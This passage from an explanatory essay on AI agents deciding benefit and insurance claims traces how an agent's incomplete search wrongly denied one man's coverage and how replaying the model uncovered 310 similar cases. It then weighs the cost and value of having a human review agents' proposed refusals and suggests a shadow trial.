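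The letter lists both the $450 and the search that found nothing, so Daniel can see what went wrong. He has no AI tool. He phones the number on the letter, and an independent adviser files his appeal during the call and asks the state to continue his coverage.

An appeals officer reads the form and Daniel's bank statement before opening the agent's summary. The statement shows $1,050 from a company she doesn't recognise. A quick search connects the company to the app, and she reverses the refusal.

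The agency then runs the stored model 20 times on Daniel's original file. In 14 runs the agent stops after the first search, and in 6 it tries the legal name and finds the wages. So Daniel could have kept his coverage without an appeal if the agent had happened to try the legal name the first time. Staff search the logs for everyone who named the same app and whose search returned nothing. They find 310 people, reopen their cases without asking them to apply, and add the legal name to the database. If the vendor had withdrawn the model, the agency couldn't have repeated the runs, but staff could still have found the other 310 people in the logs.

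### The case for letting agents refuse

A well-tested agent might make fewer mistakes than the people who now sign refusals, because it can read every page of a long file without being rushed by a heavy caseload. It could also refuse a claim within minutes and name the missing therapy note, so the doctor could send it the same afternoon. Requiring a human signature delays the decision without really protecting the patient if the person signing spends only 1.2 seconds on each case.

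The available tests don't show whether agents have reached that standard. *χ-Bench* doesn't have a strong human baseline, and *BABA-Bench* has none. The closest comparison comes from Seo and colleagues. Their review nurse agreed with the cancer specialists on 95 percent of the cases before they discussed their differences, while the best model got 88.7 percent right. But the nurse was checking the test, presumably without a queue of patients, so this doesn't show how well rushed insurance staff would do.

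Suppose 50 of every 1,000 refusals a future agent proposes are wrong, compared with about 130 of every 1,000 denials in the inspector general's 2019 sample. Having a person review all 1,000 for ten minutes each would cost about $25,000. If the reviewer catches 30 of the 50 mistakes, the insurer pays about $833 for each mistake caught. That is far less than the average cost of a nursing facility stay, $14,650. But if the refusals were all for $20 blood tests, approving all 1,000 would cost $20,000, which is less than the cost of the review.

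Human review of an agent's proposed refusals can cause delay and some wrong approvals, but it can't add wrongful refusals. Appeals are a poor substitute because, at the current appeal rate in Medicare Advantage, only about six of the 50 people would appeal. The case for requiring human review is therefore strong for expensive or urgent care, even if the agent is more accurate than the reviewer.

Regulators could still test the opposite view without putting patients at risk. For six months, an agent could record its own decision on each case while staff decide as usual with its help, and a panel that doesn't know who made which decision could judge both. If the agent did at least as well as the staff, a regulator could let it refuse inexpensive services that a patient can safely wait for, as long as anyone refused could get a prompt human review on request.
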